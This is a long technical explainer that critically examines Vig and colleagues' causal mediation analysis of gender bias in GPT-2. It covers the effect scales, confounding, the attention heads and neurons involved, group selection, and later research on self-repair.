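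The interaction can even account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein in the body and the two then attack a disease together. Patients who take the drug recover, but its direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the activated protein, and its indirect effect is zero because the activated protein is useless without the drug.

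Something similar could happen in GPT-2, because an attention head multiplies a weight by a vector. Suppose an edit makes a head start attending to a certain word and also adds gender information to the vector at that word, which had none before. Changing only the weights or only the vector would transfer no gender information, so the head's NIE would be close to zero even though the edit's effect depends on the head. This dependence would show up in the head's NDE, which would be well below the total effect.

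### The same example in logarithms

The apparent interaction of 23.1 between the imaginary neuron and other parts of GPT-2 almost vanishes and changes sign when one takes the natural logarithm of each ratio. The direct part becomes $\ln(9.8/0.14) \approx 4.25$ and the indirect part $\ln(0.20/0.14) \approx 0.36$, which add up to about 4.61. The total effect is $\ln(13.1/0.14) \approx 4.54$, so the interaction is now about −0.07.

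The reason is that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Swapping the neuron alone multiplies the score by 1.43, and making the edit without the neuron multiplies it by 70. If these factors simply multiplied, the full edit would raise the score 100-fold. It actually raises it 93.6-fold, slightly less. On the study's proportional scale, however, two factors that multiply always leave an interaction, because

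$$(1 + \text{NDE})(1 + \text{NIE}) - 1 = \text{NDE} + \text{NIE} + \text{NDE} \times \text{NIE}$$

In the example the product term would be 69 × 0.43, or about 30, which is more than the interaction of 23.1.

There is a good case for using logarithms here. The softmax function makes each word's probability proportional to the exponential of the score GPT-2 computes for it, so the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" is the difference between their scores. GPT-2 computes those scores from a vector that its layers build up by addition. If two heads each add something to the final vector and neither affects the other, their contributions to the logarithm also add up (leaving aside the rescaling of the vector). Their effects on the ratio itself multiply, so the proportional scale shows an interaction between the heads even though they act independently.

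The proportional scale is also asymmetric. A component that doubles the bias score has an effect of 1, one that halves it has an effect of −0.5, and no effect can be below −1.

So a claim that components "interact" is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. This matters for Vig and colleagues' claim that neurons act synergistically, which they base on adding up proportional effects. One of their alternative scores, the relative $\ell_\infty$ metric, uses logarithms, but their published results for it cover total and indirect effects and include no test of whether direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

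### Why the effects nearly add up on WinoBias

The expectation that effects should add up comes from linear models. Social scientists have long used a model that the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986. Leaving out the random errors, it has two equations:

$$M = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 T \qquad\qquad Y = \alpha_3 + \beta_3 T + \gamma M$$

$T$ is the treatment (0 or 1), $M$ the mediator and $Y$ the outcome. The direct effect is $\beta_3$. The indirect effect is $\beta_2\gamma$, since the treatment changes the mediator by $\beta_2$ and each unit increase in the mediator changes the outcome by $\gamma$. The total effect is their sum, $\beta_3 + \beta_2\gamma$. Imai and colleagues also analyse a version that adds a term $\kappa T M$ to the outcome, so that the mediator's influence can depend on the treatment. By their formulas, the total effect then exceeds the sum of the two pure effects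 by $\kappa\beta_2$.

VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt compared this older approach with the causal definitions in *Conceptual issues concerning mediation, interventions and composition* (2009), and showed that the causal definitions generalise it. Vig and colleagues cite their work for the point that some decompositions hold even in nonlinear models with interactions. The simple sum of NDE and NIE isn't one of them. It needs an extra condition:

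$$y_{11} - y_{10} = y_{01} - y_{00}$$

Swapping the mediator must change the score by the same amount under both prompts. Statisticians call this a no-interaction assumption.

To test the condition, Vig and colleagues computed both sides for every attention head on every WinoBias example and divided them by $y_{00}$. They then fitted a line that predicts the effect of the swap under the edited prompt from its effect under the original prompt. If the condition held perfectly, every point would lie on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.78.

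The slope and intercept are very close to the ideal. The $R^2$ is further from it, with 22% of the variation unexplained by the line, so some heads on some sentences do interact with the edit. The average direct and indirect effects can still add up to the average total effect if these interactions cancel across examples. Vig and colleagues show that the direct and indirect effects come close to the total for each of the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT2-small. They report the same for Transformer-XL and XLNet, and for GPT-2 when they change all heads at once.

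For a single head, though, a good match between the sum and the total is weak evidence of additivity. On the filtered WinoBias examples, the average total effect in GPT2-small is about 0.25. If a head had an NDE of 0.22 and an NIE of 0.02, and the two effects multiplied, the interaction would be 0.22 × 0.02 = 0.0044, which is less than 2% of the total and too small to notice on a bar chart. More generally, almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. The Professions effects are hundreds of times larger, so approximate additivity on WinoBias is no reason to expect it there.

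The slope of 1.04 is more informative because it measures the interaction relative to the small indirect effect rather than the total effect. If effects multiplied, a swap would have 1 + NDE times as much effect under the edited prompt as under the original, so direct effects of around 0.2 should give a slope of around 1.2. The fitted slope is closer to 1, the value expected if effects added. This comparison assumes that the test used GPT2-small and the filtered examples, as most of the study's detailed results do.

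The design of the prompts may help explain this. The pronoun is the last word of a WinoBias prompt, so changing "she" to "he" leaves the vectors at all the earlier words unchanged. When a researcher swaps a head's attention weights, the head combines the same earlier vectors in new proportions, and its output changes by the same amount under both prompts (apart from the share of attention the pronoun gives itself). An interaction can then arise mainly in the later layers.

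Vig and colleagues left one outlier off their plot. For that outlier, the swap raised the normalised score by 0.60 under the original prompt and 1.07 under the edited one. This is consistent with additivity failing when effects are large.

A total effect near zero might be the sum of large direct and indirect effects with opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis.

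This weakens the case for filtering the WinoBias examples by their total effect. In some of the discarded sentences, a head may have pushed the prediction strongly towards the stereotype while other parts of GPT-2 counteracted that effect.

### The objection about confounding

The first NeurIPS reviewer of Vig and colleagues' paper complained that it didn't state the assumptions behind mediation analysis. The most important assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which means that no unmeasured variable influences both the treatment and the mediator, or both the mediator and the outcome. The reviewer suspected that GPT-2's residual connections, which form the residual stream, might violate this assumption.

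The assumption is hard to satisfy in research on people. Imai and colleagues discuss a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched one of two local news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the public-order report made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order.

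They chose at random which report each student saw, but they couldn't choose how much a student cared about order. Conservative students may have cared more about it and, in some cases, been more sympathetic to the Klan. Political ideology would then distort the apparent link between the mediator and the outcome. Imai and colleagues point out that researchers can't test for this directly, even in a randomised experiment, so they developed a way to calculate how strong such confounding would have to be to overturn a result.

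The difficulty arises because each student sees only one report. Vig and colleagues argue in their longer article that a trained model does not have this problem, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt under any intervention and does not have to infer missing outcomes from observational data.

Writing a value into the neuron answers the confounding objection. The embedding of "nurse", for example, influences both the neuron and, by routes that bypass the neuron, the pronoun. If a researcher only observed GPT-2 on many prompts, the neuron's value might correlate with the probability of "she" even if no later component used it. But runs 1 and 3 both start from the embedding of "nurse" and differ only in the value written into the neuron, so the embedding can't explain any difference between $y_{00}$ and $y_{01}$. Residual connections don't confound the comparison either. When they carry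 information around the neuron, their contribution is part of the direct effect that run 4 measures.

After reading the authors' response, the reviewer raised the paper's score and recommended a clear acceptance. The response settles the question of confounding because the effects for the prompts in the study are calculated. Generalising from the 160 WinoBias examples to other sentences reintroduces uncertainty.

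The same reviewer asked how the method would work for a property with more than two values, such as a text's topic. Pearl's definitions compare one value with a reference value. With 20 topics there are 190 pairs to compare, and a neuron might matter for the difference between sport and politics but not between sport and music. Indirect effects for gender also depend on the chosen pair. A neuron's NIE for changing "nurse" to "man" may differ from its NIE for changing "nurse" to "person".

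### Mixed states and untraced routes

Imai and colleagues also mention the assumption that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. This can fail with people. For example, a patient who takes aspirin because a researcher insists on it may behave differently from one who takes it for a headache. The assumption holds automatically in GPT-2 because later layers perform the same arithmetic on a number whether GPT-2 computed it or a researcher copied it in.

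In run 3, one coordinate of a 768-number vector comes from "man" and the other 767 come from "nurse", a combination that perhaps no real sentence produces. If two coordinates always rise and fall together in ordinary text, training has never adjusted the later layers to handle one rising alone. The NIE still correctly measures the effect on the prediction in run 3, but GPT-2 may never respond that way on real text. In that case, the NIE would be a poor guide to how the model normally uses the neuron.

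Such mixtures also occur with attention heads, when a head applies the weights for "he" in a sentence that contains "she". They are less artificial than the states some other interventions produce, because a swapped value comes from a real prompt about a man or a woman. Setting a neuron to zero may give it a value it never takes on real prompts, and causal tracing, a later variant, starts from an input with added noise, which no real prompt produces. The mixture disappears if the mediator includes every neuron at the profession word, since run 3 then reproduces run 2 exactly and the NIE equals the total effect. When the mediator includes only some of these neurons, there is no general rule for how far the mixed state is from a natural one.

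An indirect effect also does not show how the change travels from the mediator to the output. Suppose swapping the activation of a neuron in layer 3 raises the probability of "he". A head in layer 5 might have carried the change directly to the last word, or an MLP layer might have transformed it first and passed it to several heads. Both routes can give the same $y_{01}$, and therefore the same NIE.

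Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* proposed a way to separate such routes. To isolate the route from the neuron through head 5-10, a researcher would give the neuron's new value to that head only and its old value to every other component that uses the neuron. The resulting change in the bias score is a path-specific effect. Such effects can be impossible to estimate in studies of people, even without confounding, but a researcher can compute them in GPT-2 with more runs of the model. Vig and colleagues recommend them as a promising next step.

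However, GPT2-small has about 23 trillion possible routes, not counting MLP layers or different word positions. In each of its twelve layers, a route can go through one of twelve heads or bypass them all, which gives $13^{12}$ combinations.

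## Measuring attention heads singly and in groups

The sentence "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" could continue with a remark about either person. For GPT-2 to give "was caring" a higher probability than "was screaming", information about the nurse or the farmer has to reach the later words, and only attention heads move information between positions. Vig and colleagues used the WinoBias sentences to find which heads move this information differently depending on the pronoun's gender.

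### Swapping the weights at the pronoun

The mediator is a head's attention weights from the last word of the prompt. To measure a head's natural indirect effect (NIE), Vig and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the sentence ending in "she", but replaced the head's weights with those from the sentence ending in "he". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "nurse" and 0.1 to "farmer" after "she", and the reverse after "he". After the swap, it copies mostly from "farmer", although the prompt still ends in "she". If the bias score rises by 5%, the head's NIE is 0.05.

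Many later researchers replace a head's whole output instead of its attention weights. At the pronoun's position the two methods are similar, because only the pronoun's own vector differs between the prompts. Swapping only the weights leaves out what the head copies from the pronoun's position back into that position.

Vig and colleagues swapped only the attention from the pronoun, which also leaves out the heads at the next word, "was". Both continuations begin with "was", so GPT-2 predicts "caring" or "screaming" from the vector at that position. Heads there can attend to "nurse", "farmer" and "she". If one of them picks up the gender of "she" straight from the word's embedding, its contribution counts towards the direct effect.

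### The leading heads in GPT2-small

A few of the 144 heads have much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues report in the conference paper that head 5-8 has the largest, followed by 5-10 and 4-6. The other seven in the top ten are 4-3, 5-5, 5-9, 6-0, 7-1, 7-5 and 7-8. All ten are in layers 4 to 7 of the model's twelve layers (numbered 0 to 11), and four are in layer 5. The middle layers also had the largest effects when the researchers swapped all twelve heads of a layer at once.

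Vig and colleagues then looked at where the top three heads attend. The stereotypical person is the nurse after "she" and the farmer after "he".

- Head 5-10 attends to the stereotypical person.
- Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that person, such as "examined the" after "nurse".
- Head 4-6 attends to the other person.

Head 5-8 attends to the noun's neighbours instead of the noun itself. Information in GPT-2 travels forwards, so by layer 5 earlier heads may have copied information about the nurse to the words that follow, which could explain this pattern. Attention often falls on adjacent words, which is one reason the study swapped all of a head's attention weights instead of testing single links such as "she" to "nurse".

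With the attention weights from "he", head 5-10 copies from the farmer, which makes "was screaming" relatively more likely. Head 4-6 is harder to explain, because its indirect effect has the same sign even though the same swap moves its attention from the farmer to the nurse. If the head simply marked the person it attends to as the pronoun's referent, the swap would favour "was caring". Perhaps later layers treat what 4-6 copies as evidence that the pronoun does not refer to that person. Attention weights show where a head copies from, but the intervention is needed to find out which way the copied information pushes the prediction.

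Jesse Vig had already identified head 5-10 in 2019 by visualizing its attention, and Kevin Clark and colleagues had found a head in layer 5 of BERT that often linked pronouns to the right noun. The other GPT-2 versions have similar heads. The table shows the three leading heads of each version on the nurse sentence.

| Version | Layers | Attends to the stereotypical person | Attends to the words after that person | Attends to the other person, or the words after |
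|---|---|---|---|---|
| distil | 6 | 3-1 | – | 2-6 |
| small | 12 | 5-10 | 5-8 | 4-6 |
| medium | 24 | 10-12 | 10-9, 6-15 | – |
| large | 36 | 16-5, 15-6 | – | 16-19 |
| xl | 48 | – | 16-5, 17-10 | 16-24 |

The third head in GPT2-distil, 3-6, spreads its attention about evenly. For most versions, these descriptions are based on one example sentence. For GPT2-small, Vig and colleagues also looked at the ten sentences with the largest total effects and found roughly the same pattern.

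In a control using a copy of GPT2-small with random weights, the effect was no longer concentrated in a few middle-layer heads, so the architecture alone doesn't produce that concentration. The control can't show that the heads are specific to stereotypes, because training also teaches GPT-2 to resolve pronouns in general.

### Two ways to choose a group

Vig and colleagues wanted to find out how many heads it takes to reproduce the effect of all 144. There are too many possible groups to test them all (about 770 trillion groups of ten alone), so they used two shortcuts.

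Top-k works as follows:

1. Measure the NIE of each head alone.
2. Sort the heads by this number.
3. Swap the weights of the first $k$ heads together and measure their joint NIE.

Greedy selection measures the heads again after every choice:

1. Start with the head that has the largest NIE.
2. Add each remaining head to the group in turn, and measure the joint NIE of the enlarged group.
3. Keep the head that raised the joint NIE most.
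4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group has $k$ heads.

Choosing $k$ of $n$ heads takes on the order of $n$ measurements with top-k and $nk$ with greedy selection. Choosing ten heads from 144 greedily takes about 1,400 measurements per sentence, but it accounts for overlap between heads. If two heads are redundant, top-k may pick both, while greedy selection will skip the second after choosing the first.

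If adding a head never lowers the joint effect, and each head adds less as the group grows, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible effect for a group of that size. But some heads do lower the effect here, and Vig and colleagues note that the second condition doesn't strictly hold either. A randomised version of greedy selection has a weaker guarantee that allows for heads that lower the effect, but they preferred the ordinary version because its results are easier to interpret. A smaller group than theirs might therefore have the same effect.

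In GPT2-small, swapping ten heads together matches the effect of swapping all 144. The first six heads chosen by greedy selection are in layers 4 and 5, and the other four are in layers 7, 1, 0 and 0. Ranking heads by individual effect gives a different end to the list, with no heads from layers 0 or 1 in the top ten. The proportion of heads needed to match the full effect is similar in the four model versions for which the article gives it (the head counts are rounded).

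| Version | Heads in all | Enough on WinoBias | Enough on Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| distil | 72 | 6% (4 heads) | 4% (3 heads) |
| small | 144 | 7% (10 heads) | 4% (6 heads) |
| medium | 384 | 8% (31 heads) | 5% (19 heads) |
| large | 720 | 6% (43 heads) | 4% (29 heads) |

The percentages barely change with model size, but the number of heads rises about tenfold from GPT2-distil to GPT2-large, so inspecting every head in the group would take far more work in the larger model.

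### How sparse is the effect?

Vig and colleagues conclude from these results that the bias is sparse. The measurements of individual heads support this well, since a few heads clearly stand out. The finding that ten heads "match" all 144 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Many heads reduce the effect when swapped. Suppose swapping ten heads together raises the bias score by 0.15, swapping thirty others raises it by 0.10, and swapping fifty more lowers it by 0.10. Swapping all ninety then raises the score by 0.15, the same as swapping the ten alone, even though the other eighty also affect it. As one adds heads in order of their contribution, the joint effect rises above the all-heads level, then falls back to it when the heads with negative effects join. Ten is only the number of heads at which the joint effect first reaches that level, so it is a poor measure of how many heads contribute.

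A stricter test would leave the ten heads unchanged and swap the other 134. The average effect would probably be close to zero, because head effects are nearly additive on WinoBias, but large effects on different sentences could cancel in that average. If the effect were also small on each sentence, the claim that the ten heads produce nearly all of the effect would be much stronger.

Vig and colleagues also chose and scored the groups on the same filtered examples, of which there were 87 for GPT2-small on WinoBias. Each greedy step picks the best of more than 130 candidates, so the winner's measured contribution will usually be partly luck. Filtering adds to this, because a sentence is more likely to pass the filter if the heads push in the expected direction on it. The same ten heads would probably have a somewhat smaller effect on fresh sentences. The problem is worse on Winogender, where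 GPT2-large has only 24 or 26 filtered examples (depending on the gender statistics used) and the selected group has about 29 heads.

The test half of WinoBias would have allowed a better check. It has 66 filtered examples for GPT2-small, enough to choose heads on one half and score them on the other. Vig and colleagues did measure single heads on both halves, on Winogender, and with and without filtering, and found that the leading heads overlap considerably. So luck is unlikely to explain why 5-8 and 5-10 rank so high, but the exact size of the group remains uncertain. (A later repetition of the analysis also picked out heads in late layers.)

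### Do the heads act independently?

Vig and colleagues compared the joint natural indirect effect (NIE) of all heads with the sum of their separate NIEs. Across the GPT-2 versions on WinoBias, the two differ by 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. The researchers infer that the heads work mostly independently and capture complementary aspects of gender bias.

How much this comparison shows depends on the model's size. If many small effects multiplied instead of adding, their sum would be about $\ln(1 + \text{NIE})$, where NIE is the joint effect. In GPT2-small, the joint effect must be between about 0.12 and 0.25, so the sum would fall short of it by roughly 6% to 11%. That is within the range of reported gaps, so the comparison can't show whether the effects add or multiply in GPT2-small. In GPT2-xl, the joint effect is above 0.5, and multiplication would leave a gap of nearly a fifth. The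 largest gap in any version is 11.3%, which favours addition. Whether the effects add or multiply, there is little sign that heads strongly amplify each other.

The joint indirect effect is also larger than the joint direct effect in every version except GPT2-distil. So in most versions over half of the response to changing "she" to "he" passes through the attention weights at the pronoun. Vig and colleagues suggest that the word embeddings may account for some of the rest. GPT-2 might give "was caring" a lower probability after "he" than after "she" in any sentence, even one without a nurse, which would be a gender stereotype about caring rather than about nurses.

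### When other components compensate

All these measurements change a head and record the final prediction. They can understate what the head does if the rest of the model compensates for the change, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when an attention layer's output is changed. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they recorded how much its output directly adds to the score of the predicted word, then replaced that output with outputs from other prompts. When they did this to layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less.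 For the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so the change in the final prediction reflected less than a third of what the layer contributes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair for single heads, which are much smaller than whole layers, in several model families, including GPT-2. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from word to word, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

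Some self-repair happens without any other component taking over. Before GPT-2 computes its word scores, it divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector, removing the head shrinks the vector, and the division then magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They expect the most important heads to stand out despite self-repair, because importance is so unevenly distributed, but warn that borderline heads may be misclassified. In the 2020 results, that is a much greater concern for the last few of the ten heads than for 5-8 or 5-10.

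A head can also matter only when others are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using GPT2-small and prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name. The right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

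Testing heads one at a time cannot distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant head, so Gong and colleagues measured each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed. Ranking heads by the increase in their effect placed a backup above a non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. Top-k selection has the same problem because it relies on individual effects. Greedy selection partly avoids it by measuring every remaining head again after swapping the heads already picked.

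The 2020 data give some evidence against strong backups among the heads that link "she" to the nurse. If such backups existed, swapping all heads together should have had a much larger effect than the sum of the separate swaps, as it did for Gong and colleagues, but the difference was at most 11.3%. This comparison covers only attention weights at the pronoun. It can't rule out compensation by the MLP layers and the final rescaling, which can respond to the swaps whether one changes a single head or all of them.

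Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights instead of removing heads, but this may not avoid the problem of compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent compensation is a fixed opposition already present in the intact model. On this account, some components always push against a certain signal in proportion to its strength, so they push less when it weakens. On the paper's scale, the normal signal is at +1, removing it moves it to 0, and replacing it with the signal from the opposite prompt moves it to −1. A swap should therefore cause about twice the response that removal does.

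Their main evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 components followed such a straight line. In GPT2-small, seven of ten heads did so on the kind of prompt that Gong and colleagues used, and all seven opposed the signal. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, and the matter isn't settled. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested backup heads in Pythia-410M by cutting only their direct connection from the heads they back up. The backup heads hardly responded, so their response to full removal of those heads must depend on more than that missing input.

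A related kind of correction seems not to affect GPT-2. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly undoes what the previous layer has just added, even when nobody intervenes. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. In the other five families, a head's immediate output would be a poorer guide to what remains after the final layer.

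Self-repair makes the small effects in the 2020 head results less informative than the large ones. Head 5-8 has a large effect on the prediction despite any compensation, but a head with an effect near zero may be irrelevant, or other parts of the model may be compensating for it.

### Other language models

Vig and colleagues repeated the head experiments on Transformer-XL and XLNet. In both models, as in GPT-2, a few heads account for most of the indirect effect.

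The masked models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, gave mixed results. Because they fill in blanks, they don't directly give a probability for a two-word continuation such as "was caring". Vig and colleagues scored the second word by showing the model the prompt and "was", followed by a blank. For the first word they tried three set-ups:

1. the prompt followed by one blank
2. the prompt followed by a blank and then the second word, "caring"
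3. the prompt followed by two blanks

They tried each method with and without the special markers that begin and end a text in these models' training, making six methods in all. In the large version of BERT, the indirect effects appear sparse under one method and not under another. Adding the markers lowers the range of BERT-large's total effects on filtered WinoBias from 0.74–0.95 to 0.30–0.43, but raises RoBERTa-large's from 0.40–0.61 to 0.86–1.03.

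For the nurse sentence, the first and third set-ups must give the same bias score. The word "was" has the same probability in both continuations, so it cancels, and "caring" and "screaming" each get the same score in both set-ups. The two bias scores can differ only on sentences whose continuations begin with different words. In the second set-up "was" doesn't cancel, because the model's input includes "caring" or "screaming" when it fills the blank.

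Vig and colleagues suspect that the masked models differ from the others because of how continuations are scored. The direction of attention may also matter. In BERT, unlike GPT-2, words before the pronoun can attend to it, so the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer" change when "she" becomes "he". Swapping only the attention weights misses the information that heads copy from those changed vectors, and a better way of scoring "was caring" wouldn't recover it.

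## Measuring neurons at the profession word

Vig and colleagues measured neurons at the profession word, where the information about gender enters GPT-2, and attention heads at the pronoun that ends each WinoBias prompt. The neuron experiments used the short Professions prompts, such as "The nurse said that", and the set-gender edit, which changes "nurse" to "man".

### What the researchers swapped

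In the 2020 study, a neuron is one coordinate of the profession word's vector at a given layer. Vig and colleagues write it as $h_{l,i,k}$, where $l$ is the layer, $i$ the word and $k$ the coordinate, and swap its value between the "nurse" and "man" prompts.

The article defines $h$ only as the word's representation in a layer. This could be the residual stream at the end of the layer, or only the output of the layer's MLP, which GPT-2 adds to the residual stream. Swapping one coordinate of $h$ in layer 5 would replace everything the embedding and five layers have added to that coordinate under the first reading, but only what one MLP adds under the second.

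The number of neurons doesn't show which reading is correct, because both vectors have the same length. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the same method to other models and counted 9,984 neurons for 12 layers and 25,600 for 24. These counts fit both readings. Under either reading, a neuron in the 2020 study is neither a hidden unit inside an MLP layer nor a whole MLP output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal research on neural networks, discusses individual neurons and full MLP output vectors as separate choices of mediator.

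### Large effects early, a small rise in the middle

Vig and colleagues summarised each layer by the average natural indirect effect (NIE) of its strongest 5% of neurons, which is 38 neurons per layer in GPT2-small. In every trained version of GPT-2, the embedding (layer 0) and the first layer have the largest effects. Even there, the average is at most about 0.05, so swapping one of these neurons raises the bias score by at most about 5% on average. The effects then drop sharply and rise a little in the middle layers, which later work also linked to factual recall.

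The paper contrasts this with the attention heads, whose largest effects are in the middle layers. The two results are compatible because the experiments measure effects at different positions in different sentences. Information has to be in the vector at "nurse" before a head at a later word can copy it, so the profession word should matter in earlier layers than the attention at the end of the prompt.

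The architecture also determines part of the curve in advance, because a change at "nurse" can reach the pronoun only through attention heads in later layers. A change to the embedding can pass through twelve layers of heads, and a change after layer 10 can pass through two. No heads remain after layer 12, so the neurons of the last layer must have an indirect effect of exactly zero.

Results on grammar show how much the word's position matters. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to study how GPT-2 predicts "confuses" or "confuse" after a singular or plural subject. When other words separate the subject from the verb, the effects peak at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero at the final layer. When the verb comes straight after the subject, GPT-2 predicts it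 from the subject's vector, and the effects keep rising in the higher layers.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with random weights. Its effects were highest at layer 0 too, although they caution that the values may be too small to mean anything. The rise in the middle layers, however, must come from training, because nothing in the architecture requires it and the randomly initialized GPT2-small in the 2020 study doesn't have it. The rise is therefore more informative than the much larger early peak.

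In newer models, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found bias neurons mostly in the deepest layers. Silencing them cut bias scores by 22% to 85%. These neurons are hidden units inside MLP layers, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the early peak.

### Swapping the whole embedding

Suppose a researcher runs "The nurse said that" and replaces all 768 coordinates of the embedding of "nurse" with those of "man". GPT-2 has no other information about the word. The two words are in the same place in the sentence, so their position vectors are the same as well. Every later calculation is therefore identical to the run on "The man said that". In the notation of the four runs, $y_{01} = y_{11}$, and so

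$$\text{NIE}_{\text{embedding}} = \frac{y_{11}}{y_{00}} - 1 = \text{TE}$$

The same is true of any larger group of neurons that includes the whole embedding. As Vig and colleagues point out, the direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total trivially when they swap all neurons at once. This means the neuron results are not evidence that GPT-2's gender bias is decomposable.

The two prompts differ only in the embedding of the profession word, so that embedding as a whole must produce the entire effect. This would be true even of a model that had random weights or had learned no stereotypes, which weakens the claim that the early layers matter most.

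Measuring single neurons does add information, because it shows that some of the embedding's 768 coordinates stand out. The effect could instead have been spread evenly over all of them.

### Stripes across the layers

Vig and colleagues plotted the effects of the first 100 coordinates in GPT2-distil on a grid, with one row for each layer. The grid showed vertical stripes, where the same coordinate had a similar effect in two or more neighbouring layers. They considered two explanations, chance and the residual connections that carry a vector from one layer to the next. They compared these by counting the stripes between each pair of layers, then shuffling the numbering of the neurons and counting again. Chance accounted for fewer of the stripes in the higher layers.

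Residual connections are a natural explanation for the stripes if the swap covers the residual stream. If layer 4 adds almost nothing to coordinate 57, that coordinate has nearly the same value before and after layer 4, so swapping it has nearly the same effect in both places. If the swap covers only MLP outputs, the stripes are more surprising, because neighbouring MLP layers would have to write similar gender information into the same coordinate.

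The authors suggest that GPT-2's representation of the word settles gradually, which may partly explain why early neurons matter more, since they haven't settled yet and contribute more to the other neurons. But early neurons would matter more even without this, because a change to them passes through more layers of attention heads.

### How many neurons match the joint effect?

Greedy selection was feasible for attention heads but too slow for neurons, so Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and added them in sets of 96. In GPT2-small, about 4% of the neurons (about 400) were enough to match the effect of swapping all of them. Of these, 57% came from layers 0 and 1, which contain only 15% of the model's neurons.

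The 4% figure is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems, because swapping the embedding alone matches the joint effect by construction, and the embedding has only 7.7% of the neurons in GPT2-small (768 of 9,984). The ranking therefore only cut the number of neurons to about half of what would suffice in any model. The embedding's share shrinks as models get deeper, to 4% in GPT2-medium and 2% in GPT2-xl, where a group of 4% would not be evidence of sparsity.

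Many neurons reduce the effect, as many heads do, so the group reaches the full effect before it includes every neuron that contributes. A few prompts can dominate the Professions average, so a group of neurons could match the average of 112 without matching the effect on a typical prompt.

Ranking neurons one at a time may also miss those that matter mainly in combination. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched for a group directly. They trained a mask to select which units to change at the profession word, learned the new values for those units, and applied a penalty for each additional unit. They used data from the 2020 study but tested an LSTM, an older kind of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. Changing an average of 5.7 units reversed the model's preference between "he" and "she" in about 96% of the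 examples.

In a parallel test on verb agreement, De Cao and colleagues repeated their search 25 times. The same two units appeared in every run, though an earlier search by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, which tested units one at a time, had missed them.

This is a different kind of sparsity, though, because the search can set units to whatever values flip the pronoun, while the 2020 study swaps in values from a real prompt. A few units at extreme values might override a preference that many units normally produce together.

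The 2020 study also has no control to test whether the leading neurons are specific to gender. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes more than gender, because it replaces a profession with a word that isn't one. Mueller and colleagues included such a control in their work on verb agreement. They compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects in multilingual BERT to the leading neurons for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable", and the two groups hardly overlapped.

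### Do neurons amplify one another?

Vig and colleagues added up the separate indirect effects of all neurons and compared the sum with the joint effect. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Version | Sum of separate NIEs | Joint NIE | ln(1 + joint NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
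| xl | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

The joint effect is 19 to 78 times the sum, whereas the two were close for attention heads. This gap is the main basis for the claim of synergy.

But a gap like this can arise without any neuron making another more effective. If 100 neurons each multiplied the bias score by 1.05 whatever the others did, their separate effects would be 0.05 each and add up to 5. Together they would multiply the score by $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, for a joint effect of about 130. These numbers are close to the real figures for GPT2-distil.

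If effects multiply in this way, the logarithms add up:

$$\ln(1 + \text{NIE}_{\text{joint}}) = \sum_i \ln(1 + \text{NIE}_i) \approx \sum_i \text{NIE}_i$$

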